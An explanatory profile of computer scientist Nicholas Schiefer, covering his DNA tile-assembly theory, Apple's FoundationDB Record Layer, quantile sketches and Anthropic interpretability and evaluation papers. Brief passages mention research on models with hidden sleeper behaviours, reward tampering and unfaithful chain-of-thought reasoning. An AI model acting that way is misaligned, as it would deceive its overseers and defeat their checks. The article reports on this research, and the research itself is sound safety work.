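# Nicholas Schiefer: career and research, from algorithms to AI alignment at Anthropic

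## Education, employment and present role

Nicholas Schiefer is a computer scientist who joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, in 2022. Before that, Schiefer studied molecular computing as an undergraduate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), wrote database software at Apple, and earned a master's degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with a thesis on summarising streams of data. At Anthropic, Schiefer has co-authored papers on the inner workings of language models, ways of testing them, and models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave.

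Universities and Schiefer's own papers provide solid evidence for parts of his career, but some of the dates come only from a commercial career directory.

### Language models, alignment and Anthropic

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, trained to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token, so the penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. After each comparison, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and it does this over an enormous amount of text.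 To write something, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A network trained only in this way continues text. It may well follow a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore train it further to act as an assistant, using example conversations and judgements about which of two answers is better. Safety training is further training meant to remove harmful or unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for a crime.

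Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Safety training is one tool for this, but it is limited because it acts only on behaviour that developers can see and score. A model could behave well under those conditions and differently when they change. Schiefer co-authored several papers about this problem.

Former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. *Core Views on AI Safety* traces the company's outlook to the growth of AI models. In 2019, members of the team that later founded Anthropic worked out "scaling laws", which showed that AI systems improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data. The same team led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model with more than 173 billion parameters. By then, the computation used for the largest models was growing about tenfold a year.

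If that continues, people will eventually have to supervise systems that are better than they are at the task. In the Effective Altruism Forum version of its essay, *Anthropic Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic compares this to chess, where a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Developers of a system more competent than human experts would be in the novice's position, and the results could be dire if the system's goals conflicted with theirs. Anthropic calls this the technical alignment problem.

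### From a science fair to MIT, 2012–2017

The first dated record is Society for Science's *Intel ISEF 2012*, the winners' page for that year's Intel International Science and Engineering Fair. It lists Schiefer, then 17 and from Ontario, as one of two winners of the $50,000 Intel Foundation Young Scientist Award, for a project on search. Schiefer also won the best-of-category prize in computer science. More than 1,500 students from about 70 countries competed.

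The winners' page confirms who won, but not that the prizewinner is the later Anthropic researcher. That link rests on the name, the field and a set of early jobs listed in *Nicholas Schiefer*, a profile in The Org, a commercial company directory. The profile lists him as a research associate at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, a student employee at IBM and, in 2012, an intern at the currency-trading firm OANDA. These jobs fit an Ontario student who won a computer science prize, and nothing in the other records contradicts the link.

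Several of the dates below come only from The Org and need some caution. Its profile lists no sources and puts Anthropic's size at 11 to 50 employees, which the company outgrew years ago. Where a university record or a paper covers the same facts, it should take precedence.

The Org lists Schiefer at Caltech as a teaching assistant and undergraduate researcher from January 2013 to June 2016, with a bachelor's degree in computer science. There is first-hand support for the research role in *Erik Winfree*, the CV of a Caltech professor who works on computing with DNA. Winfree lists Schiefer among former undergraduate advisees, with the note "CS undergraduate research 2014-2016". Many of the others on the list are marked as students who came for a single summer. Schiefer's entry has no such mark and spans three calendar years, so this was more than a summer project. The entry doesn't mention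 a senior thesis, which Winfree notes for some other students.

The CSauthors bibliography *Nicholas Schiefer*, generated automatically from a database of computer science papers, lists two papers that fit those years, one from 2015 and one from 2016. Both appeared in the proceedings of a conference on DNA computing and molecular programming.

The Org is the only source for Schiefer's bachelor's degree, since Winfree's CV mentions supervising him but not his graduation. There is little reason to doubt the degree, because MIT later awarded Schiefer a master's, which normally requires a bachelor's.

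Schiefer's next position is the least documented in the record. According to The Org, he was a "Research Fellow and Assistant" at MIT from September 2016 to November 2017, but the record lists no degree or adviser for this period. A 2018 conference paper in the CSauthors bibliography, on an algorithm for sparse matrices (tables of numbers that are mostly zeros), could well have come out of his time there, since conference papers tend to appear some months after the work. The bibliography gives only titles and venues, not affiliations, so it can't confirm the connection.

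### Apple and the master's degree, 2017–2022

The Org, an online directory, lists Schiefer as a software engineer for iCloud, Apple's online storage service, from November 2017 to August 2020. *FoundationDB Record Layer* (Chrysafis, Collins and colleagues, 2019) describes a database system that Apple had built and released as open source, and lists all thirteen authors, including Schiefer, under "Apple, Inc." This confirms that Schiefer worked at Apple around the beginning of 2019, but the iCloud job title and the start and end dates come only from the directory.

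The Apple engineer and the Anthropic researcher can safely be treated as the same person, because an account connected to each links to the same personal website, nicholasschiefer.com. The first account, "nschiefer" on the code-sharing site GitHub, displays the Apple engineer's database software, the Record Layer, at the top of its page. The second, *Nicholas Schiefer* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and papers, has the same username and lists Anthropic as its organisation.

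According to The Org, Schiefer returned to MIT as a research assistant in August 2020. This second stay ended with a Master of Science (S.M.) in electrical engineering and computer science, which The Org shortens to computer science. The MIT library's entry for Schiefer's thesis, *Learned Interpolation for Better Streaming Quantiles with Worst Case Guarantees*, gives September 2022 as the date of issue and names the adviser as Piotr Indyk, an MIT professor who works on algorithms for very large data sets. None of these records lists a doctorate.

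The Org lists Schiefer at MIT until August 2022 and at Anthropic from May 2022, an overlap of about three months. Students sometimes take jobs before finishing a thesis, and Schiefer most likely started at Anthropic before completing the degree. The library gives the thesis an issue date of September 2022 and a submission date of 19 October. It is less clear whether the MIT post continued through that summer, as The Org may have extended the entry to the end of the degree.

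Publication dates are a poor guide to who employed Schiefer when the work was done, because papers come out late and the two lines of research overlapped. For 2022, the CSauthors bibliography lists seven papers on the safety or inner workings of neural networks and one on software that keeps its users' data on their own devices. A paper version of the thesis work and another paper on databases came out in 2023, by which time Schiefer was certainly at Anthropic.

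### At Anthropic since 2022

Schiefer's May 2022 start date at Anthropic comes from The Org. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, which Henighan, Carter and colleagues published on 5 January 2023, provides first-hand confirmation that he worked there, listing him as an author and Anthropic as the only affiliation. Together with the 2022 papers, it leaves little doubt about the year, though the month could be slightly off.

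Schiefer's title in the directory is "Member of Technical Staff", and no other title is on record. AI companies, including Anthropic, use this title for researchers and engineers at very different levels, so it doesn't indicate rank or speciality. No team is on record either. The Org doesn't list one for Schiefer, and Anthropic's page on alignment research, as of autumn 2026, doesn't name any staff. Anthropic divides its published research among several teams, including Alignment, Interpretability and Societal Impacts, and Schiefer's papers would fit all three. Schiefer may have moved between teams, or the boundaries between them may be loose, but both are guesses.

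The career records also contain no reason for Schiefer's move from databases and algorithms to AI safety. In *Intelligence Testing*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, Schiefer and Sam Bowman, a specialist in evaluating language models, discuss how to measure what AI systems can do when the best of them already score near the top of the standard tests. Schiefer lets Bowman answer first because, he says, Bowman "invented about half of those" tests.

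Schiefer's GitHub account has a small sign of an earlier interest in language models. Next to the database software, it displays a copy of BIG-bench, a large shared collection of tests for these models. The account still gives its location as Cambridge, Massachusetts, so the copy may date from his years at MIT. However, the copy is undated and isn't enough to establish why he moved into AI research.

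Schiefer is probably still at Anthropic, but the most recent evidence is weak. Schiefer's Hugging Face account still listed Anthropic as the organisation in June 2026. People do not always update such accounts when they change jobs, and the six papers attached to this one all date from between June 2023 and January 2024. A paper from 2025 or 2026 listing Schiefer's affiliation as Anthropic would be much better evidence, but the documented publications end in 2024, the most recent year in the CSauthors bibliography, when *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, on models that tamper with their own rewards, came out.

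### What an author list can show

Most of Schiefer's publications at Anthropic are group work, sometimes with dozens of authors. Someone listed in the middle may have designed the experiment, run part of it, maintained the shared software, or commented on drafts. Readers used to other fields may misinterpret the order of names, because conventions differ between fields and even between papers from the same company.

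Schiefer is listed twelfth of thirteen on the Apple paper by Chrysafis and colleagues, but the names are in alphabetical order, from Chrysafis to Shraer, so his position doesn't indicate what he contributed.

Henighan and colleagues' author list gives more detail than most. Asterisks mark four of the eight authors as "Core Research Contributor", and another symbol marks Christopher Olah as the corresponding author. Schiefer is listed seventh with no mark, and so was not one of the four core contributors. The paper also has a contribution statement, which lists what each author did.

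Where a paper does not state what each author contributed, the evidence shows little more than that Schiefer co-authored it, and the findings belong to the group. The number of papers does not show Schiefer's share of the work either. The CSauthors bibliography lists at least 26 from 2015 to 2024, but it counts *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper, and it counts a paper with dozens of authors the same as one with three. The master's thesis is the only work in the record that Schiefer wrote alone.

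## Technical work before Anthropic

Much of Schiefer's work before Anthropic is about economy, such as answering questions about a huge data set with very little memory.

### Apodora: searching very short texts

Search engines have traditionally ranked pages partly by counting words. A page that uses "earthquake" twelve times is probably more about earthquakes than a page that uses it once. This method works poorly for tweets, which in 2012 could have at most 140 characters. Most words in a tweet appear only once, so all tweets containing "earthquake" get much the same score, and one that says "temblor" instead gets none.

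Schiefer called this problem "microsearch", according to CNW's *Seventeen-Year-Old Canadian student awarded $50,000 from the Intel Foundation* (2012), a press release about his science fair prize. His program, Apodora, searched for related words as well as the ones the user typed. In an example from Perkins's *Young scientists, inventors and mathematicians score big*, a search for "earthquake" also finds texts with "quake", "temblor" and "shock". This finds relevant tweets that a plain search would miss, but it can also return irrelevant ones, since many tweets containing "shock" have nothing to do with earthquakes. The program therefore needs a way to measure how closely two words are related.

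The project's full title, which Society for Science gives as "Apodora: Markov Chain-Inspired Microsearch", suggests that Markov chains inspired that measure. A Markov chain is a process that moves at random from one state to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A natural way to use one here is to treat each word as a state and move from it to words that often appear in the same texts. Starting from "earthquake", the chain might reach "quake" in one step and "temblor" in two, even if no tweet contains both "earthquake" and "temblor". Words that the chain reaches often would count as closely related.

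This is a guess at the method, because neither the award listing nor the press coverage explains it. Neither gives accuracy figures, so Apodora is hard to compare with other search programs of the time.

### Self-assembling tiles with chemical control

At Caltech, Schiefer and Winfree studied molecules that assemble themselves into structures. Strands of DNA bind when their sequences match, so researchers can make tiny DNA tiles whose edges stick only to chosen tiles. In solution, the tiles join into a larger pattern.

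Winfree had already developed a mathematical version of this process, the abstract tile assembly model. Each tile is a square, and each side has a label and a bond strength. A tile joins a growing structure only if the strengths of its matching sides add up to at least a threshold, called the temperature. At temperature 2, a tile with two bonds of strength 1 must match two neighbours. It effectively takes two inputs, and its other two sides pass a result to later tiles. Winfree proved that tiles of this kind can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, given enough room.

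A tile responds only to the sides it touches, so if one end of the structure depends on something at the other end, the information has to travel through the tiles in between.

A chemical reaction network has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is a list of reactions, such as X₁ + X₂ → Y₁ + Y₂, between molecules in a well-mixed solution. The molecules can act as signals throughout the solution, but they have no positions and so can't form a shape. In *Universal Computation and Optimal Construction* (2015), Schiefer and Winfree combined the two models.

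In *ALCH*, a later paper by a different group, Klinge, Lathrop and colleagues (2020) explain how the combined model works. Reactions in the solution create the tiles, so the reaction network controls which tiles are available and when. When a tile joins the structure, it releases a signal molecule, and the next reaction can require that molecule. The signal molecule can also reverse this step by removing a tile, but only if the tile's bonds are exactly at the threshold strength. A program can therefore add one tile, wait until it is in place, add another, and later remove both.

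This makes computation fairly straightforward. A stack is a form of memory in which a machine adds and removes items only at one end, and a machine with two stacks can compute anything a general-purpose computer can. A row of tiles can serve as a stack, since each tile added to the end stores one more symbol. Schiefer and Winfree used machines with several stacks to prove that their model can carry out any computation efficiently, even if the structure can grow without limit in only one dimension.

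Their main result on shapes concerns the size of the program needed to build one. The Kolmogorov complexity of a shape is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A square with a million tiles on each side has low complexity because a short program can describe it, while a random blob of the same size has high complexity. In the older tile model, a program close to this minimum length can build any connected shape, but only at a much larger scale, because the computation needs the space of a big block of tiles for each point of the shape. Schiefer and Winfree used chemical control to remove the need for this enlargement.

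In a second paper, *Time Complexity of Computation and Construction* (2016), Schiefer and Winfree added reaction speeds to the model and studied how long computations take. They showed that the model can solve yes-or-no problems as efficiently as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It can solve some search problems more efficiently, because many structures can try different guesses at the same time.

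These are the problems where every correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that a machine can check within f(n) steps, for an input of length n. Finding the proof may take far longer than checking it. The chemical model needs time proportional to at most f(n) + n + log c to get the right answer with probability 1 − e⁻ᶜ. Making the model more reliable therefore adds little time. With c = 20, the chance of failure is about two in a billion, and log c is only about 3.

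The main limitation is volume, which grows exponentially with n. Trying every possible 100-bit answer at once would take about 10³⁰ structures, far more than any laboratory could make. The paper also proves limits on parallel computation in the model, including a bound that rules out efficient parallel stack machines.

Both papers are theoretical. In *Publications*, an annotated list from his laboratory, the DNA and Natural Algorithms Group, Winfree notes that tiles and reaction networks can each be implemented systematically in DNA, but that a compelling implementation of the combination was "not yet available". According to the note on the 2016 paper, full proofs were to appear in a longer journal version, which the list does not include.

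Klinge and colleagues later wrote a programming language for the combined model and used it to settle an open question, showing that the model can build infinite shapes that tiles alone cannot. One example is a staircase in which tall columns alternate with columns one tile high. Tiles alone would have to pass the height of each tall column to the next through a column only one tile high, which would take infinitely many kinds of tile. With chemical control, a program can build a temporary column, use it to measure the height of the previous step, and then remove it.

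They used the same technique to build the Sierpinski triangle, a repeating pattern of triangles within triangles, without any filler tiles. In a longer version of the paper, Klinge, Lathrop and colleagues added a related pattern, the Sierpinski carpet. No one yet knows whether tiles alone can build the carpet.

### Apple's FoundationDB Record Layer

Schiefer's work at Apple, on the Record Layer software library for FoundationDB, was much closer to everyday use. FoundationDB is a database that stores pairs of keys and values, sorted by key, across many machines. It supports transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. The Record Layer adds two features that FoundationDB lacks: records with named fields, and indexes for finding records by their contents.

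The main difficulty was the number of separate users, or tenants, that one system had to serve. The library gives each tenant a "record store", a complete logical database with its own records and indexes. Each store occupies its own continuous, non-overlapping range of keys, which keeps tenants' data separate. Apple moves a tenant to another group of machines by copying that range.

The library is also stateless, so the servers running it keep no information between requests. If an app asks for a long list of notes and receives the first hundred, an ordinary database server might keep track of where the list stopped. With the Record Layer, the server instead sends the app a "continuation", a small piece of data that marks the place. The app sends it back to get more notes, and any server can carry on from there. If a server fails, Apple can restart it without losing anyone's place, and it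 can handle more traffic by starting more servers.

Continuations also help with FoundationDB's five-second limit on transactions, because the library can split a long search into several transactions. Because of this design, the library lacks some ordinary database operations. For example, it does not sort results in memory, so it can return records in a given order only if an index for that order already exists.

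CloudKit, the service that stores and synchronises data for apps on Apple devices, gives every user a separate record store for each app. With hundreds of millions of users, it had billions of these databases. Chrysafis and colleagues found that most of the private databases in their sample held less than a kilobyte of data, while some public databases, shared by all users of an app, can reach terabytes.

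CloudKit previously ran on the Cassandra database. It grouped records into zones, and every update to a zone had to change a single counter. Updates could therefore conflict even when two people were editing different notes in a shared zone. The Record Layer removed the counter, so updates conflict only when they involve the same data. It also updates indexes as part of each change. The old system updated most indexes later, so a search could miss a record the user had just saved.

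These are improvements in what the system can do. Chrysafis and colleagues did not compare the speed of the two versions, but they did measure the extra work the library creates. On average, a query read about 38 keys, of which about 6 were overhead. Requests for single records were less efficient, reading about 13 keys, more than half of them overhead. It is unknown which parts of the library Schiefer wrote.

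### Quantile sketches

Schiefer's own contribution is much clearer in the research on quantiles at MIT. The best-known quantile is the median, the value with half the data below it. Companies often track others, such as the response time that 99% of requests to a website stay under. A computer can easily find exact quantiles if it can store and sort all the data, but that becomes impractical when billions of values arrive one after another. A quantile sketch is a small summary that the computer updates as the data comes in.

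The rank of a value q is the number of items in the data that are less than or equal to q. For a stream of n items, a sketch with error ε must give a rank within εn of the true one. If n = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, the sketch can return anything from 490,000 to 510,000 for a value whose true rank is 500,000. This limits the error in rank but not in value, so if the data has a large gap near the median, a small error in rank can cause a large error in the estimated median.

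The KLL sketch, named after Karnin, Lang and Liberty, has a guarantee of this kind. It stores items in a series of small lists called compactors. When a compactor is full, the algorithm sorts its items and chooses at random whether to keep those in odd or even positions. It moves the kept items to the next compactor, where each counts double.

For example, among the items 2, 4, 7 and 9, the rank of 7.5 is 3. If the algorithm keeps 2 and 7, each counts twice and the estimate is 4. If it keeps 4 and 9, the estimate is 2. The estimate is off by one in either case but right on average, so the errors tend to cancel out over many rounds. The largest errors come from the last compactors in the series, where a single item may stand for thousands of original ones.

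The best version of KLL answers a query with a failure probability of at most δ using space that is at most a constant multiple of (1/ε) log log(1/δ). Karnin, Lang and Liberty proved that no sketch can improve on this by more than a constant factor. But their proof is about the worst possible data, and KLL is often far from the best choice on real data. Many systems, including Apache Spark, instead use t-digest, which groups nearby values into clusters. T-digest is often much more accurate than KLL, but its error can be arbitrarily large on some inputs.

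Schiefer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learned Interpolation for Better Streaming Quantile Approximation with Worst-Case Guarantees*, tried to get the advantages of both. They kept most of the KLL sketch but replaced the last few compactors with a new structure, the linear compactor. KLL treats all the weight of a stored item as if it sat exactly at that item's value. A linear compactor spreads the weight evenly over the gap between the item and the one before it. For neighbouring items a and b, where b has weight w, a query q between them counts this share of b's weight:

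w × (q − a) / (b − a)

Suppose a is 100, b is 200 and w is 1,000. For a query at 150, KLL counts none of b's weight, because 200 is greater than 150. The linear compactor counts 500, which is right if the original values were spread evenly between 100 and 200, as they roughly are in much real data. If they were all 199, KLL would be right and the linear compactor would be off by 500.

When the linear compactor is full, the algorithm discards half of its items and adds each one's weight to the next remaining item. The estimated ranks at the remaining items stay the same. Of the ways to do this, the algorithm picks the one with the smallest maximum error at the discarded items.

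The lower compactors work exactly as in KLL, so the existing proof covers them. For the linear compactor, Schiefer and colleagues showed that the error from each round is at most the largest total weight of any group of neighbouring discarded items, then added up the errors over all rounds. The resulting sketch answers a single query within the permitted error with probability 1 − δ, using O((1/ε) (log log(1/δ))²) space. This matches the simpler version of KLL that most software uses, and is a factor of log log(1/δ) above the theoretical minimum. The bound worsens exponentially with the number of compactors replaced, so the experiments replaced only one, two or three.

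Schiefer and colleagues tested the method on three large data sets, in random order, sorted order and two orders that can be difficult for sketches. T-digest did much worse than KLL on one of these, which alternates between the smallest and largest remaining values. With two compactors replaced, the new sketch's error ranged from 3 times worse to 10 times better than KLL's, and from 10 times worse to 20 times better than t-digest's. These ranges are wide partly because they compare one method's worst results with the other's best. The gains were largest on a data set about books, whose values are smoothly distributed. The program processed data at about a third of the speed of highly optimised KLL software.

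The result is a useful compromise, though t-digest was still more accurate in some of the tests. The method works only on numbers, because the formula subtracts one value from another. KLL can handle anything that has an order, such as names.

Schiefer appears to have done a large part of this work. The abstract of his master's thesis is almost identical to the paper's, and the paper lists him first, followed by the other five authors in alphabetical order. Theoretical computer scientists usually list all authors alphabetically, so this exception suggests that he was the main contributor.

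Łukasiewicz, Tětek and Veselý took the idea further in *SplineSketch* (2025). Their sketch divides the range of the data into buckets, adjusts them as data arrives and fits smooth curves through them instead of straight lines. It has a near-optimal worst-case guarantee, and its error was 2 to 20 times smaller than t-digest's on a range of data sets in which no single value was very common. Schiefer and colleagues' advantage over t-digest was less consistent.

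### Neural networks and the Weisfeiler-Lehman test

While at MIT, Schiefer also worked on the theory of neural networks for graphs. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them, such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule. Two graphs are isomorphic if they have the same structure, even if their nodes are named or drawn differently. No known method checks this quickly for every pair of graphs, so programs often use a shortcut, the Weisfeiler-Lehman test.

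The test starts by giving every node the same label. In each round, every node gets a new label based on its own label and those of its neighbours, so nodes with different surroundings end up with different labels. If the two graphs ever have different collections of labels, they can't be isomorphic, but if the collections always match, the test is inconclusive. For instance, it can't distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, because every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours and so always gets the same label as the others.

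A graph neural network works in a similar way. In each round, every node sends a list of numbers to its neighbours, combines the lists it receives and puts the result through a small neural network to get a new list. By 2019, Xu et al. and Morris et al. had shown that these networks can distinguish exactly the same graphs as the Weisfeiler-Lehman test. But for graphs with n nodes, the version by Xu et al. could need 2ⁿ parameters or more, which is impractical even for n = 100. The version by Morris et al. needed only some fixed power of n, but it needed different parameters for different graphs. In both versions, the messages between nodes had a length proportional to n.

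In *Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test*, Aamand, Chen and colleagues (2022) reduced the messages to O(log n) bits and the network to polylog(n) parameters (a fixed power of log n). For a graph with a million nodes, log₂ n is only about 20.

Adding up short messages can destroy information. For example, if one node receives the labels 01 and 10 and another receives 00 and 11, adding the labels position by position gives 11 for both, so the nodes look the same even though their neighbours differ. The older constructions avoided this by giving every possible label its own position in a very long list.

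Aamand and colleagues used random labels instead. If two nodes have different neighbours, the sums agree at any one position with probability at most 2/3. The chance that they agree at every position shrinks quickly as the labels get longer, and with 40 positions it is less than one in ten million. The network then converts each sum into a number and uses it to look up the node's next random label. A full table of random labels would make the network large again, so it computes each bit when needed, using a pseudorandom generator, a small circuit that turns a few random bits into many that look random. The same parameters can work for any graph, with a small chance of error.

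Aamand and colleagues also proved that the messages can't be much shorter. They considered a graph made of many separate stars, each with a central node and a different number of nodes around it. To label the nodes correctly, the network must pass on the size of each star within two rounds, which takes a number of bits proportional to log n. They also proved that the number of units in the network must, in some cases, grow at least in proportion to log n. Their construction uses a higher power of log n, which leaves a gap between the number of units they used and the minimum they proved.

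In experiments on random graphs, messages of about 3 log n bits were enough to reproduce the test in at least 70% of trials. On a citation network of 2,708 scientific papers, 35 bits were enough in all 30 trials. These experiments simulated the calculations with truly random labels, without building the neural networks or using the pseudorandom generator. They support the claim about message length but give little evidence of how the full construction would perform. The paper also doesn't show that ordinary training would find such a small network. Its eight authors are listed alphabetically, as on the Apple paper.

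Researchers have since questioned whether the test is a good way to judge graph neural networks. In *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* (2023), Subramonian, Williams and colleagues surveyed 18 people who work with machine learning on graphs and compared their assumptions about the test with what it measures. They concluded that the test can be irrelevant to real tasks and that networks that do well by this standard may not do well on new data. They recommended judging networks with benchmarks based on the tasks people want them to perform.

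## Interpretability and evaluation papers at Anthropic

At Anthropic, Schiefer moved from proving what networks can compute to studying what trained networks do. Some of the papers from 2022 and 2023 examine the internal workings of networks, and others test how language models behave. The models are several generations old, so the numbers below apply to the AI of that time.

### Superposition

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network's internal computations represent. A network consists largely of neurons, simple units that each output a number. Some neurons, called monosemantic, respond to one recognisable feature of the input, such as a dog's snout in a picture. Many others, especially in language models, respond to several unrelated features. These polysemantic neurons make interpretability much harder.

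In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested one explanation for this. Superposition is the storing of more features in a network than it has dimensions, at the price of interference between them. They trained tiny networks on artificial data, so they knew exactly what the features were. Each network squeezes a list x of feature values into a shorter list, then tries to recover the original:

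x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W gives each feature a direction in the smaller space, b is a list of adjustments called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared error, counting errors on important features more heavily.

The simplest example in "Toy Models of Superposition" is a network with two dimensions for storing five features. If the features are always present, the network stores only the two most important, each in its own dimension. If each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

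Rarity matters because the network makes errors when features coincide. Suppose the five directions have length 1 and only feature 1 is present, at full strength. The reading is 1 along its own direction, about 0.31 along the two neighbouring ones and −0.81 along the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias can remove the 0.31s. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for feature 2, which is absent, is 0.62. When each feature is present 10% of the time, two or more coincide in only about 8% of inputs, so the errors are rare enough to tolerate. At 50%, they would coincide in 81% of inputs.

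Schiefer is fourth of the 16 authors and one of the core research contributors. The contribution statement credits Elhage and Schiefer, with help from Christopher Olah, with discovering the geometry that appears when all features are equally important and equally rare. For this they used networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

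Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores the feature, and the denominator adds up how much all the features, including this one, overlap with its direction. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, one in an opposite pair scores 1/2, and one in a pentagon scores 2/5. As the features became rarer, the scores clustered at particular fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedrons and 2/3 for triangles, instead of falling smoothly. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance this was partly a quirk of the toy model. Researchers at Redwood Research and OpenAI independently reproduced some of the geometry, so it was not a programming error.

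The statement also credits Schiefer and Dawn Drain with clarifying the connection to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few measurements. Compressed sensing is close to Schiefer's work on compact summaries at MIT. Elhage and colleagues thank Piotr Indyk, Schiefer's thesis adviser, for discussing the results.

The motive for this work was safety. If researchers could list every feature in a network, they could begin to check, for example, that it has no mechanism for deliberate deception. Superposition makes this harder because features no longer match individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues suggested training networks without superposition, working out the features' directions after training, or combining the two. They expected removing superposition to make a network of a given size perform considerably worse.

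Later work supports this. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses similar toy models, with 1,000 features, to connect superposition to the steady improvement of AI models as they grow. The toy models stored each feature almost fully or hardly at all, and favoured common features. If superposition is part of why larger models work better, developers will be reluctant to give it up.

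### Engineering monosemantic neurons

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), Jermyn, Schiefer and Evan Hubinger tried to train networks whose neurons are easier to interpret. Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, later led *Sleeper Agents*, a study of models with hidden behaviours.

Their main task had 512 features, each present with probability 1/64, so an average input contained eight. A fixed random formula mixed the features into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover them, usually with 1,024 neurons. To measure how monosemantic a neuron was, they divided its response to its strongest feature by the sum of its responses to all features. A neuron that responds with 3 to one feature, 1 to another and 0 to the rest scores 0.75. They counted a neuron as monosemantic only if it scored above 0.999.

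The first result was that networks equally accurate at this task could differ greatly in how interpretable they were. The difference depended on the learning rate, the size of the steps in which training changes the parameters. Low rates produced many polysemantic neurons. At the highest rate in one comparison, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two.

Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while polysemantic ones had positive biases. This makes sense because the 64 numbers mix the features together, and a negative bias keeps a neuron inactive unless its input is strong enough, which screens out weak signals from the wrong features.

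Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at around −1. Inputs to the neurons were typically only about 1/8 at that stage, so no neuron fired and the network couldn't learn. They used weight decay to move the biases slowly back towards zero until some neurons fired and ordinary training could begin. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with about the same error as before. A more standard method, which penalises neurons for being active, did about as well.

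The negative start raised the error slightly with 256 to 512 neurons and lowered it slightly when there were more neurons than features. Extra neurons need more computation, which Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce by removing connections. But this raised the error so much that fully connected networks did better with the same amount of computation.

The method also had limits within the toy setting. Monosemantic neurons became scarce as the average number of features in an input approached 64, the number of dimensions, and almost none remained at 128. A harder task, which involved calculating absolute values, needed slower decay and therefore longer training.

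The most monosemantic networks were simple enough to explain. A typical monosemantic neuron outputs nothing until its feature reaches a strength of about 0.4, because a weaker signal is probably interference. When a feature has two neurons, the second makes the estimate more accurate at high strengths. About 65 polysemantic neurons remained, and together they nudged every output up slightly. There were always slightly more of them than dimensions, with 33 for 32 dimensions and 130 for 128. Jermyn and colleagues could explain why the two numbers were close, but not why there were a few extra neurons. They also couldn't explain the most polysemantic networks, where an explanation would have been most useful.

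According to the contribution statement, Adam Jermyn designed the toy model, ran the basic experiments and wrote most of the paper. Jermyn and Schiefer together identified the bias as a sign of monosemanticity, the observation on which the method is based. Schiefer also suggested the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the learning rate schedule and ways to speed up the code, and gave advice on the decay.

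### Whether models know what they know

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) studies whether a model can judge its own answers. Schiefer is seventh of 36 authors, and the contribution statement lists him among many who worked on evaluations. Saurav Kadavath and Jared Kaplan designed and ran most of the experiments.

They first tested calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. It did much worse when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", which it seemed biased against choosing.

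For open questions, the researchers had the model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true or false. They took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. With no examples in the prompt, this was usually near 50% and not very informative. It became more useful when they added examples and showed the model several of its own attempts. For instance, before judging "James Monroe" as the third US president, the model might see a list that also included Thomas Jefferson twice. Answers with a confidence above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and the gap grew with the size of the model. The extra attempts helped less with long answers, such as computer code.

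Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they could answer it. They collected 30 answers each to many trivia questions and used the share that were correct as the target. They scored the predictions by the chance that a question the model could answer got a higher rating than one it couldn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The largest model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on completing stories. Training on other tasks as well, including story completion, raised the story score to 0.85.

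The predictions also changed with information in the prompt. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, the model predicted an 18% chance that it knew the answer. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall of fame to the prompt raised this to 78%.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether a model can predict what it knows or has only learned which questions are hard for everyone. They compared two models trained on different text, using only questions that one could answer and the other couldn't. The first model's average predicted chance of answering correctly was 46% for the questions only it got right and 41% for those only the other got right. The second model's figures were 48% and 41%. These differences suggest that the models have a little self-knowledge.

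Most of these models had only learned to predict text. Versions trained further with human feedback looked badly calibrated at first, but adjusting a single setting largely fixed this. Models can still be inconsistent about what they know. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as a type of brown coal, but said it didn't know when the same question began by asking whether it knew the answer. Further training made its responses agree.

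### Whether written reasoning affects the answer

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It could help people supervise AI, but only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model really reached the answer. A model might settle on an answer first and then write a justification that had no effect on that answer.

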